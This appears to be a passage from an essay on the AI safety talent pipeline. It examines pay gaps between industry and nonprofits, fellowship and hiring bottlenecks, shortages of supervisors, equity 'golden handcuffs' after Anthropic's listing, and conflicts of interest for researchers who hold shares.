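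*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, follows 42,000 AI researchers in the United States from 2001 to 2021. The economists used names, universities and locations to match people in a large database of academic papers to US Census Bureau data on their employers and pay. They counted anyone who had published most often in AI or a closely related field as an AI researcher. They were able to match 63% of the author entries on papers. The employment data let them follow people who had stopped publishing, whom earlier studies tended to lose.

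Between 2001 and 2021, the pay gap between top AI researchers in industry and those at universities grew from about $294,000 to $1.5 million, in 2015 dollars. At the 99th percentile of earnings in each sector, researchers in industry made $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while those at universities made $301,000 and $392,000. These figures include vested shares but not any later gain in their value, so they probably understate top pay in industry.

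Ordinary researchers faced a much smaller gap. In 2011–2021, men in industry averaged about $158,000 a year and men at universities $93,000. That difference of $65,000 was up from $21,000 in the previous decade. For women, the difference grew from $9,000 to $36,000. University averages include doctoral students and part-time teachers, whose numbers grew with the field, so professors' salaries fell less than the averages did.

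More people left as the gap grew. The share of university AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. If nobody returned, universities would lose about 29% of a group of researchers over a decade at 3.4% a year, compared with 20% at 2.2%.

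These figures fit the model only loosely. The pay gap at the top grew fivefold, while the exit rate rose by about half. One reason may be that few researchers get the highest offers. For a typical researcher the gap was tens of thousands of dollars, and many may have been willing to give up that much for a university job. The model also assumes that researchers must choose between the two jobs, but not all of them have to. The share of university AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and those figures leave out most consulting.

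The timing can't establish that pay caused the moves. Top salaries rose sharply after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. More young researchers moved to large, long-established firms after 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Both advances made computing power and private data more valuable for research, and companies had far more of each than universities did. So researchers may have become less willing to give up pay to stay at a university in the same years that the pay gap widened.

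Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left a university for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This is better than comparing leavers with people who stayed, because everyone in the comparison was willing to change jobs. Three years after the move, AI researchers who had gone to industry earned 63% more than those who had moved between universities, relative to their pay before the move. Among scientists in general, the difference was 23%. The AI researchers who went to industry also wrote about 65% fewer papers a year and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year. They obtained about six times as many patents, from a low starting point.

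Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) had no pay data for their earlier study, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*. They inferred careers from the affiliations on 786,118 AI papers published between 2000 and 2020, and kept the roughly 60,700 researchers whom they could observe over at least five years. Of these, 8% had moved from universities or other public institutions to industry, 3% had always been in industry, and the rest had never left universities or other public institutions. More people moved into industry than out of it, although a fair number came back.

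They also estimated that researchers were more likely to move in a given year if they had more citations or were early in their careers. People who had published on deep learning, the method behind modern AI, were about 76% more likely to move, but the difference fell to about 19% once Jurowetzki and colleagues allowed for citations and other factors. They had no salary data, so they could not tell whether deep-learning researchers left for the money or for computing power that their universities lacked. Their method will also miss some moves, because it relies on papers and people publish much less after joining a company.

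### What carries over to safety researchers

The university studies suggest that safety nonprofits will lose young people most often and face the widest pay gaps for the people companies value most. Some people do return after a few years at a company, but about 70% of leavers remained in industry, so someone who plans to return may well stay. The Census data can't show whether those who stayed had intended to return.

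The fall in publishing may also carry over to safety research, where it matters more than in many other subjects. A way to detect deception in models, for example, helps other developers only if they learn about it. Company safety teams do publish, and OpenAI's posting for the monitoring job lists publishable research among the duties, "when results advance the broader science of alignment", but the company decides what to publish. Akcigit and colleagues also suggest that universities are well placed for long-term work on alignment and safety, which companies may neglect for commercial reasons. This is their opinion, since they have no separate data on safety research.

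The study counts every employer outside colleges, universities and similar schools as industry, which is a serious problem for using it to measure drift toward AI companies. A professor who left for METR or a hospital would be counted as having gone to industry. The 3.4% is therefore a rate of leaving universities, and only some of those who left went to build AI models.

Researchers also accept lower pay for different reasons. A university researcher who turns down a company keeps her freedom to choose problems and publish. Someone who turns it down because she thinks more powerful AI might kill everyone could be willing to give up far more pay, perhaps any amount. But a frontier company can offer a safety researcher nearly the same work for more money, and if she believes its safety team does the most good, she has no reason to accept a pay cut. So safety researchers may be harder than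 the average academic to recruit for capabilities work, but easier to recruit for company safety teams. The size of these differences can't be estimated from the university data.

The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before the salaries in the table. Akcigit and colleagues found that the increase in young researchers' departures after 2017 was to firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. Google, founded in 1998, reached that age only after 2017, which may account for some of the increase. OpenAI and Anthropic, which now offer some of the largest packages, are too young to be in that category.

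### People who refuse the money and people who come for it

Some people choose safety work over much higher pay. Neel Nanda gave up a likely job at a trading firm for a year of safety internships, and the commenter who could earn ten times his income in a capabilities job still refuses to take one. These cases don't show how common such choices are, because people who accept less money for a cause have more reason to talk about it than people who take the higher salary. The staff of low-paying nonprofits are weak evidence of that too, because some may never have had an offer from a company.

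Researchers who already work for AI companies also give reasons besides money for changing jobs. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that top researchers care about computing power, influence over what the company builds, and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Meta spent heavily to attract leading researchers, and several soon left, some for OpenAI. However, these researchers were moving between very well-paid jobs, and some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before a stock-market listing. Their moves show that researchers don't always take the highest offer, but are weak evidence of how much anyone would give up to leave the industry.

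Even wealthy people may not feel free to take a lower salary. A financial adviser told Axios that engineers with large shareholdings often ask what would happen if their luck changed. Some researchers expect AI to automate part of their work and want to earn what they can while their skills are scarce. For them, a company job is also insurance against earning less later, so a nonprofit would have to make up for that lost security as well as for the difference in this year's pay.

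High pay can also be a problem for an employer that wants people who believe in its purpose. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern about new staff coming for the money instead of the mission. The report relies on one unnamed source's account of what Amodei said, so it is weak evidence of his views and doesn't show how many recruits came for the money. Many people found the reported concern funny. In The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, the engineer Gergely Orosz observes that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company, which makes it an odd employer to complain.

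Even so, the worry would be reasonable under the model. When a nonprofit pays less than an applicant could get elsewhere, her acceptance is evidence that she values the work. When a company pays the most, people who care about the mission and people who care only about money both accept, so the company has to tell them apart some other way. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's interviewers reportedly probe whether candidates fear the technology enough, but a candidate who wants the salary can learn what answer to give.

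People who worry about AI can still work at AI companies. The Next Web mentions a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies warned that AI could develop faster than people can control it. Some signers may believe they can do more good inside the companies. For others, leaving may mean a real pay cut, though one smaller than the pay gap. Anyone with unvested shares would also lose them by leaving.

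### Higher salaries at nonprofits

METR has responded to the gap by raising its salaries substantially. In May 2024 it advertised a research scientist job at $158,000 to $365,000. An April 2025 posting listed the same minimum but a lower maximum of $276,000, perhaps because the jobs differed. In March 2026 the range in *Member of Technical Staff, Research* was $250,000 to $450,000, and METR was open to paying "much higher" for very experienced and exceptional researchers. In June the range was $286,000 to $503,000, with a minimum 81% above the one in 2024 and 2025.

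METR, a nonprofit, describes its base salaries on its *Careers* page as "competitive with top AI labs". The table largely supports this for salary alone. METR's range is higher at both ends than OpenAI's for monitoring models' reasoning. Compared with OpenAI's range for misalignment research, it starts $9,000 lower but ends $58,000 higher. The claim doesn't hold for total pay, because METR has no shares to offer. For a researcher who could earn a million dollars at a company, METR has closed perhaps a third of the gap since April 2025, comparing the tops of its salary ranges then and now. Companies' pay has probably risen since then, so the gap may have narrowed by less.

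Nonprofits can't close the rest of the gap without far more money from donors. Closing a gap of $500,000 a year for each of 100 researchers would cost $50 million a year, about a third of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away in 2025 for courses, fellowships and other programmes. A funder could instead pay for 100 more researchers at $500,000 each. Raising pay is the better use of the money only if it keeps people the nonprofits would struggle to replace.

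Another objection is that high salaries would attract the people whom Amodei reportedly worries about. This objection is weaker if METR raises pay only partway toward what companies offer. Someone who could get a million dollars from a company and accepts $500,000 from METR still gives up half her pay, so METR can take her acceptance as a sign of commitment. Higher pay would also help people with children, debts or relatives to support, who may care just as much about the work but can't afford as large a sacrifice.

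It is unknown whether METR's pay rises have helped it compete with companies for staff, because its job postings show what it offered but not who accepted. Finding out would require knowing how many people with company offers turned METR down before and after the rises, and how many of its staff left for companies. Even if METR filled every opening, the recruits might have come from other nonprofits. Its lowest advertised salary is now $66,000 above the highest in the Center for AI Safety's posting, so a researcher at the Center could get a large rise by moving to METR and still work on safety.

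## Too few safety posts for the people trained to fill them

Many people who train for safety work would end up in other jobs even if every safety nonprofit matched OpenAI's pay. Fellowships seem to train far more people than safety employers hire, and companies building AI products want many of the same skills.

A fellow might leave MATS in August with a half-finished paper and no job offer. She first applies for an extension. MATS funds extensions of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts it has accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. While she finishes the paper, she applies to nonprofits, government institutes and company safety teams, which turn her down, often for lack of experience. She can then try for a grant or another fellowship, and some people do this several times. The essay *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls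 this "fellowship hopping" and notes that most people who do it are also applying for jobs. Eventually her money runs low, an AI company offers her a permanent job training models, and she takes it, intending it to be temporary.

This is a diversion as defined earlier, but nobody had offered her a safety post that she could turn down for a higher salary. Fellowships run by companies don't guarantee a post either. When Anthropic launched its own fellowship, it said that fellows would work full time with its researchers for six months but would not officially be its employees.

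Looking for a post also takes a lot of unpaid time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant's record, lists 22 hours spent on a MATS application that ended without an offer, 13 of them on separate applications to mentors. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes an applicant who spent most of seven months, starting in March 2025, applying for jobs and fellowships. The applicant came to think that "entry-level" positions were "practically impossible" for entry-level people to get, and now advises such people to start doing safety work unpaid if they have enough savings, but people without savings need a salary.

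### One group of fellows in 2024

MATS ran a four-month extension for 36 fellows from April to July 2024, and 18 of them reported what they were doing about five months after the funding ended. Eleven worked on safety full time and four did some safety-related work, but few had a permanent post. Six were doing independent research and four were taking doctorates. One worked at a technical safety organisation by one count in the report, and about three worked at established organisations by another. Three had no paid work.

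Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who planned to and succeeded. One person joined a frontier company in a technical job outside safety, and one, possibly the same person, was building skills in industry. So at most two of the 18 had drifted after five months. Half the group didn't answer, and hiring has changed since 2024, so these numbers are a poor guide to present outcomes. Later MATS surveys report better outcomes, but mainly engaged and successful alumni answer them. The 2024 group still shows how many people can be doing safety work without a safety employer. Fellows had to find their own money even for the extension, generally from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, has since announced that it will close it and start the Transformative AI Fund.

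### Applicants and openings

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for its summer 2026 programme, up from 1,184 four cohorts earlier, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. It made about 120 offers, one for every 18 applicants. MATS also lists the 120 places on its website, but the number of applicants comes from this unsigned analysis of its application data. About 600 people reached the last stage, and about 63 of those without an offer went on a waiting list, according to a companion analysis by MATS (2026).

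Selection on this scale depends partly on luck. In three earlier MATS cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows. Mentors rated only people who had got in, so applications may be better at separating strong from weak candidates across the whole pool. Near the cut-off, though, MATS probably rejects many people who would have done about as well as those it accepts.

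Other fellowships are also hard to get into. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by staff at one of them, estimates that it accepts about 3.5% of applicants. One commenter on the essay guesses that acceptance rates across the field have hardly changed in two years because programmes have grown along with demand. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

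These rates measure how many people want training. Drift depends more on how many trained people compete for each post, which nobody has counted. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review by Weronika Żurek, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. The 2025 count of the field found about 1,100 full-time workers, technical and non-technical. If the field grew by half in a year, it would add about 550 posts, or roughly one for every four fellows. Competition may well be less severe, because the 2025 count was probably low, some fellows are students who don't want a job yet, and anyone who completes two fellowships in a year may count twice. But even if only half the fellows wanted a post, about two would compete for each.

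Job adverts also suggest that junior posts are scarce. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) covers every advert in the public hiring systems of eight safety organisations on 17 June. Of the 69 open roles, about four (6%) counted as early-career, meaning that the advert had a title such as "intern" or "junior" or stated a minimum of no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had a senior title, such as director or chief of staff. Only 11 adverts stated a minimum number of years' experience, and the median among those was four.

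Eight organisations on one day are a small sample, and most of the other job titles didn't indicate seniority, so a strong beginner might have got some of those jobs. Employers also fill many posts without advertising them. AIS Hiring Snapshot argues that this makes entry even harder than its figures suggest, but unadvertised posts also include those filled by mentors hiring their own fellows, so entry could be either harder or easier than the figures suggest.

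AIS Hiring Snapshot counted Anthropic's adverts separately and found nearly the same share of early-career roles. A fellow whom nonprofits reject as too inexperienced may therefore be too inexperienced for a frontier company as well. Her chances there are better mainly because the company has many more openings. Otherwise she is more likely to find work at a smaller AI company or an ordinary software firm.

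Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asks how a field can be short of people when each new post seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. The most likely answer is that the applicants are not the people the field is short of.

### Why employers turn juniors away

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, at nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. He found that technical employers mainly lack senior people who can supervise. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before her supervision gets worse. An organisation with money for five more juniors may therefore hire none, and wait for someone who can choose her own problems and work unsupervised from the start.

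A bad hire hurts such an employer because it uses up supervision that nobody else can provide. So employers trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a researcher they respect, more than degrees, interviews or publications. Fellowships help people get jobs because a mentor has watched the fellow work for about three months. But if the mentor isn't hiring, the fellow depends on the mentor's reputation with other employers.

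Frontier companies have another reason to pass over fellows. They separate safety research from the work of putting its results into products. If a researcher finds a way to make a model refuse dangerous requests, an engineer then has to build it into the product without making the model worse at programming or following ordinary instructions. Companies usually fill these implementation jobs with their existing engineers, who already know the systems. An engineer who has spent three years on the company's commercial models may have a better chance of getting one of these jobs than someone who has spent a year training for safety work elsewhere.

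AI tools may increase the number of trained people who can't find a safety post. Some teams now have AI agents write whole features, and senior engineers get more out of these agents because they notice badly designed code that juniors tend to accept. Employers told Teichman that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years.

The study reports impressions from interviews and does not count vacancies, and MATS has not formally checked how well the predictions in its 2024 version held up. MATS also has an interest in the subject because it raises money to train people, but most of those people are juniors, so that interest is unlikely to lead it to exaggerate the surplus of juniors.

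### A hundred people and thirty posts

The pay model in the previous section assumed everyone had two offers. If the same 100 people want safety work at equal pay but nonprofits have only 30 posts, 70 of them go elsewhere. The number of people in safety work is the smaller of the number of posts and the number of people willing to take them at the current pay gap.

| Yearly pay gap | People willing to take a safety post | Posts filled, out of 30 | What would add people to safety work |
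|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | More posts |
| $150,000 | 60 | 30 | More posts |
| $400,000 | 30 | 30 | More posts and higher pay together |
| $700,000 | 10 | 10 | Higher pay |

When the pay gap is $700,000, 20 posts are vacant, and narrowing the gap to $600,000 fills them. When the gap is $150,000, a pay rise only adds to the number of applicants without posts. When it is $400,000, all 30 willing people have posts. A pay rise of $100,000 would then attract 30 more applicants, but the nonprofit could hire them only by creating more posts. The $15 million payroll increase in the earlier example is based on the nonprofit creating those posts.

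With a fixed budget, a pay rise can reduce the number of people in safety work. A nonprofit with $9 million can pay 30 researchers $300,000 each, or 22 researchers $400,000 each. The higher salary would give it 60 willing applicants to choose from, but the rise makes sense only if the best 22 would achieve more than the original 30.

Real employers face both problems at once, because many juniors are waiting for posts while supervisor posts are hard to fill. Suppose the 30 posts consist of six seniors who each supervise four juniors. If one senior leaves for a company and nobody can replace her, the nonprofit loses four junior posts too. If an extra $400,000 a year would have kept her, the raise would have saved five posts for $80,000 each. The four-to-one ratio is invented, but if supervision is as scarce as Teichman's interviews suggest, the pay gap for seniors causes part of the shortage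 of junior posts. In that case, raising supervisors' pay might help juniors more than raising their own pay would.

### Working in industry first

If no safety employer will hire someone now, a company job that makes her more employable looks sensible. 80,000 Hours supported this plan of learning in industry and returning to safety later, with some warnings. Whether it works depends on what the job teaches her, whether a safety post is open to her afterwards, and whether she still wants one.

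The evidence that companies teach useful skills is fairly good for engineering. Employers told MATS that they wanted people who could find their way around large codebases and work across teams, which is difficult to learn in a three-month project. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several leaders of safety organisations recommended startups as places to gain engineering and operations experience. Several also said that a course or fellowship could be enough to prepare talented people, or those with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, for a safety post. They excluded technical AI research from this.

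The plan of taking a company job first and moving into safety later looks weaker for research posts. Teichman's interviewees put great weight on research taste, meaning the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing, and on recommendations from safety researchers they know. Someone on a product team is unlikely to gain much of either. She might do better on a research team at a frontier company, particularly if she works near its safety staff.

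Whether her return adds anyone to safety work depends on how senior she has become. If she comes back as a mid-level researcher while all 30 posts are full, she displaces someone else, but if she can supervise four juniors, she can make room for them and herself. Suppose that 21 of the 70 people who went elsewhere return after five years and that five of them can supervise. If funders pay for the posts, the field can add those five people and 20 juniors. The other 16 would have to compete for the junior posts or for vacancies. The plan is therefore much better for people likely to become supervisors. At a frontier company she may not need to leave, since the company fills its safety implementation jobs from its existing engineers.

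No one has published a count of how many people who meant to return did. The closest evidence is the Census study of university researchers, in which roughly 30% of those who left for industry were no longer there after five years. Some of them may have stopped working or taken other jobs instead of going back. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* raises the concern that career choices are "sticky", meaning that people who commit to one kind of job become much less likely to leave it, but gives no figures. This evidence suggests that someone who plans to return probably won't, even before allowing for the larger pay cut she is likely to face by then.

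### More supervisors and more organisations

Some of the remedies that employers suggested to MATS are about choosing candidates. Mentors could write a structured assessment of each fellow instead of the usual glowing reference. Organisations could run four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates. Both would help employers find the right person, but neither would create more posts unless it also showed that some fellows need less supervision than employers fear.

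Training supervisors would add posts more directly. Żurek writes that research managers, who help researchers plan projects and keep them on course, are especially hard to find but need not be great researchers themselves. Fellows in the 2024 extension found their research managers more helpful than in the main programme, largely because their mentors had less time. This suggests that a manager can take over part of a senior researcher's work, though the fellows' opinions don't show that their research improved.

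Ryan Kidd's preferred remedy is to found more organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he reports that fellowship applications to MATS are growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of safety researchers is growing by a factor of 1.25. Over three years, that would mean nearly six times as many applicants and about twice as many researchers. Completed applications to MATS have grown more slowly, by a factor of 1.9 over four cohorts, but still faster than the number of researchers. Kidd thinks the field gives founders less status, and often less money, than researchers. He has also blamed the field's "highly elite" job market on a lack of founders, field-builders and grantmakers. About a tenth of MATS alumni have co-founded something, and in autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to start organisations.

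Żurek found no solid evidence that founders are scarce. She thinks there may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. New organisations also need supervisors, and a senior researcher who leaves one nonprofit to start another takes her supervision away from her old colleagues. Neel Nanda, in a comment on Kidd's essay, doubts that the field should urge junior people to found organisations, because founders constantly have to make hard judgements with no mentor to defer to. He struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

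A new organisation can also become part of the drift. Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the forum where Kidd published the essay, expects many young founders to build "vaguely safety-adjacent" training tasks and sell them to the big AI companies. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such startups from the AI safety community, though there might be others, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

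More broadly, Habryka objects that fast growth lowers quality. As a field offers more money and prestige, more people learn to pass its selection tests without caring about its purpose, and employers find it harder to tell who cares. He thinks the typical MATS fellow has become worse with each recent cohort, and that by the end of a programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd disputes this, and says that fellows' ratings from mentors and scores on a coding test have consistently risen.

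MATS's 2026 analysis supports neither claim well. Coding test scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them, and the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. Kidd and Habryka agree that more mentors now look mainly for skill at running experiments, so steady ratings don't show whether fellows care about catastrophic risk, the quality most likely to keep them from drifting away from safety work. A fellow who took part in both the fourth and eighth cohorts guessed that quality had fallen slightly. Most people in the eighth were very concerned about the danger, he said, but he had met some who had hardly thought about it.

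Recruiting more people without adding safety posts could also send recruits directly to capabilities teams. Another commenter on Kidd's essay spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping to recruit for MIRI, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could go wrong, at workshops for people who might work on the problem. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived with little interest in AI safety and left having decided to work on it. A few months later that person quit a job outside machine learning to do capabilities work at OpenAI, and was still doing it when the commenter wrote.

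## What companies offer besides pay, and what keeps people there

Besides pay, frontier companies offer better models to study, more computing power and stronger teams. Some people join for these things, the money or the experience, planning to leave after a few years, and then find leaving harder than they expected.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes models less likely to deceive users. At a frontier company she can apply the method to the newest model before its release, train a second version without it, and compare the two. At a nonprofit she would probably have to use a smaller, openly available model and hope that the result also holds for larger ones. At the company she can also ask the people who trained the model about any odd behaviour.

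Even well-funded AI startups may struggle to match the computing power of the largest AI companies. In *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) report that three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab went back to OpenAI in January 2026. The startup had raised about $2 billion, but they suggest it may still have had trouble getting enough chips, because Nvidia gives priority to companies that buy in enormous volumes. A safety nonprofit has far less to spend. However, a former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had more to do with money. The three were also not leaving safety jobs, so the case is weak evidence of what safety researchers want.

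A famous employer's name also helps with later jobs, and prestige was one of Ngo's reasons for joining OpenAI. A well-known name probably matters most to people early in their careers, who have little other evidence of their ability.

### Advice to join a company

People may also join because advisers they trust recommend it. 80,000 Hours' career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the main statement of that advice, gave qualified support to learning in industry first. The review may have considerable influence, since a fifth of respondents to Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named 80,000 Hours among the strongest influences on their careers.

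The organisation's recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks a frontier company is the best place for some readers to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, but that some jobs there might be extremely harmful. It favours technical safety research, some governance work, writing policies for the safe release of models, and protecting models from theft. It advises against most other jobs, including building more powerful models, marketing and fundraising, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed.

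Someone who followed this advice closely would rarely drift away from safety work, at least if safety work at companies counts. A less careful reader may remember mainly that frontier companies are among the best places to gain AI skills. Companies can also redirect careful readers. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for other jobs instead, so someone who applies to a safety team could end up in a capabilities job. 80,000 Hours gives no figure for how often this happens.

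As of September 2026, 80,000 Hours had last substantially updated the review in August 2024. It has made smaller edits since, but the review still describes the leading companies as they were in summer 2024. The advice draws on three surveys of people 80,000 Hours regards as experts, so it is informed opinion, not a study of what happened to people who took these jobs. 80,000 Hours discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show that anyone softened the advice, and the review is quite critical of OpenAI.

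### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, after almost seven years. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. He isn't a typical technical recruit, but few people have explained a move like this as fully.

Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the job might be the best way for him to help the world through the arrival of advanced AI, though he wasn't confident of this. He thought his background suited the work. He had also written about AI companies from a distance for years, wanted to see for himself how they work, and expected to learn a great deal even if he didn't stay.

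He himself raised the objection that the greatest danger may come from models that disobey such a document, in which case improving it would help little. He answered that a model could also do great harm while obeying a badly written one, and that the document matters for other risks, such as people using AI to gain power.

He put the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important part in one. He thought no private company should be able to impose this risk on everyone. He still expected Anthropic to do more good than harm, mainly because a leading company can do things that others can't, such as sharing alignment research on the newest models and setting good standards for the industry. He also thought particular people could do good inside the company even if he was wrong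 about it.

Carlsmith considered other reasons safety-minded people might stay away. Some think they should campaign from outside for limits on AI development. He supports such limits, but he thinks the world also needs to learn how to make powerful AI safe, and that people inside companies can help bring limits about. Another objection is that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. He called this a real concern but was willing to add to it because he thought this particular job was better at Anthropic than elsewhere.

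He also worried that a company job would restrict what he could say. Before starting, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He accepted that informal pressure might still influence him.

Readers disagreed about whether these answers were good enough. One thought the essay read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and suggested that Carlsmith could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat for an international treaty. Another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the objections and answers differently. A third hoped he would help outsiders judge how far to trust the company.

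Carlsmith has not drifted by the task test if the document's main aim is to reduce harm. A critic could reply that a model with a reliable, pleasant character is also easier to sell. Carlsmith did not give higher pay as a reason for the move, but he weighed the value of his shares when readers asked why he was accepting them.

### Unvested shares and stock-market listings

Pay can become a stronger reason to stay than it was to join. Suppose a nonprofit pays $300,000 a year, and a company pays $400,000 plus shares that vest over four years and are worth $300,000 a year, a gap of $400,000. A researcher would give up as much as $600,000 a year to work at the nonprofit, but it has no opening, so she joins the company and plans to leave when one comes up. One does a year later, but by then the share price has tripled. Her unvested shares are now worth $900,000 a year, which widens the gap to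 $1 million, so she stays, even though her opinion of AI risk and her willingness to accept lower pay haven't changed.

This effect may weaken after four years. If the company then grants her new shares worth $300,000 a year at the higher price, the gap falls back to $400,000. But by then she may have taken out a mortgage or changed her views. 80,000 Hours uses the common term "golden handcuffs" for pay that stops people from leaving as soon as they think they should.

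Anthropic's listing made its employees' holdings much easier to value. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from Hill, a firm that tracks shares in private companies, that about 5,100 of roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth more than $1 million and nearly 600 held more than $100 million. Compton reports a combined $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. These are outside estimates, and the average hides large differences between early and recent recruits. Total wealth is also a poor guide to how strongly shares keep someone at a company, because employees who leave lose only their unvested shares.

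An employee can normally resign during the lock-up after an IPO and keep the shares that have vested, but many of Anthropic's staff cannot sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Someone with several million dollars in cash could then afford to spend the rest of her career at a nonprofit, so the shares that had kept her at the company for years would make it easy to leave. Palazzolo raised that possibility on the day trading began, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*

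OpenAI has not gone public. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive calling September an "ill-advised moment to go public". In November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would list when it felt the time was right (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*). OpenAI's staff may therefore still have a listing to wait for, while Anthropic's staff no longer do.

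The evidence that shares keep people from leaving is mostly expert opinion. Andrew Benson, Hill's founder, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that employees were reluctant to leave because they knew what it would cost them, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. But the company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its staff in September 2026 had been there for less than two years. Few of them would have left so soon anyway, and many may simply like their jobs.

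If Benson is right, departures should rise after large vesting dates and again in spring 2027. If they don't, enjoyment of the work or belief in the company would better explain why people stay. A rise would not show that people were returning to safety work, because they might retire or found startups instead.

Shares can also make it harder to return to work outside AI companies. 80,000 Hours points out that governments and independent testing organisations may be wary of an applicant who still has a financial stake in one. She could solve this by selling her shares, but only once the lock-up allows it.

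### Colleagues who think the risks are under control

Suppose a researcher takes a capabilities job to learn, planning to leave after two years. Every day she works with intelligent, likeable people who think their company is handling the risks well. By then she may agree with them and lose her reason for leaving. The same change of mind could make a safety researcher willing to move to a pre-training team.

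80,000 Hours warned about this kind of change. It doubts that many employees reverse their opinions completely, since it thinks the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But it expects that someone who joins believing the company is too careless could come to worry less, partly for social reasons.

Colleagues can also change a person's mind with good arguments. They often know more than outsiders about how the newest models behave, and some fears about AI may be mistaken. Carlsmith planned to stay in touch with people with a range of views, but he refused to promise that his own would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions.

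Employees can't easily tell whether evidence persuaded them or they wanted to agree with friends. One rough check is whether the same arguments convince well-informed people who don't work for the company. Another is whether inside knowledge ever makes an employee more worried, as it should if the company's safety problems are sometimes worse than they look from outside.

Most of the evidence that company jobs change people's views in this way consists of recollections and warnings. To test the claim, researchers would have to question people with company offers before they decide and again two years later, then compare those who joined with those who declined. If both groups' views changed by the same amount, the job would be an unlikely cause. A survey of current employees wouldn't be enough, because companies tend to hire people who already believe in them. Nonprofit staff also spend their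 days with people who agree with them, and a reader of Carlsmith's essay noted that AI pessimists face the same bias.

### Judging a risk that pays

Profiting from AI may also lead someone to misjudge its dangers, even without influence from colleagues. Suppose a safety researcher with $10 million in her employer's shares tests a new model and finds ambiguous signs of deception. If she recommends a delay, her shares may lose value. She can be honest and still be biased, for example by checking an alarming result three times and a reassuring one only once. Her work then does less to reduce harm, but her job title stays the same and outsiders can't see the change.

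A reader argued to Carlsmith that anyone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if it isn't. An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that the shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that they had never thought about the loss when arguing inside the company for commercially costly measures. Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought that friendships, a secure and respected job and the pleasure of being in the know caused far more bias than shares did.

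Refusing shares could also affect how people receive a warning. Outsiders are more likely to believe someone who has no stake in the company. Inside the company, an employee who argues for a costly delay may be more persuasive if she owns shares and can say that she will lose money too.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and thought it was greatest for the company's leaders, but he still took the shares. He expected to be able to give some of the money away, and he valued financial security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the ability to help his family. He pointed out that a salary can bias people too, since an employee may keep quiet to protect it.

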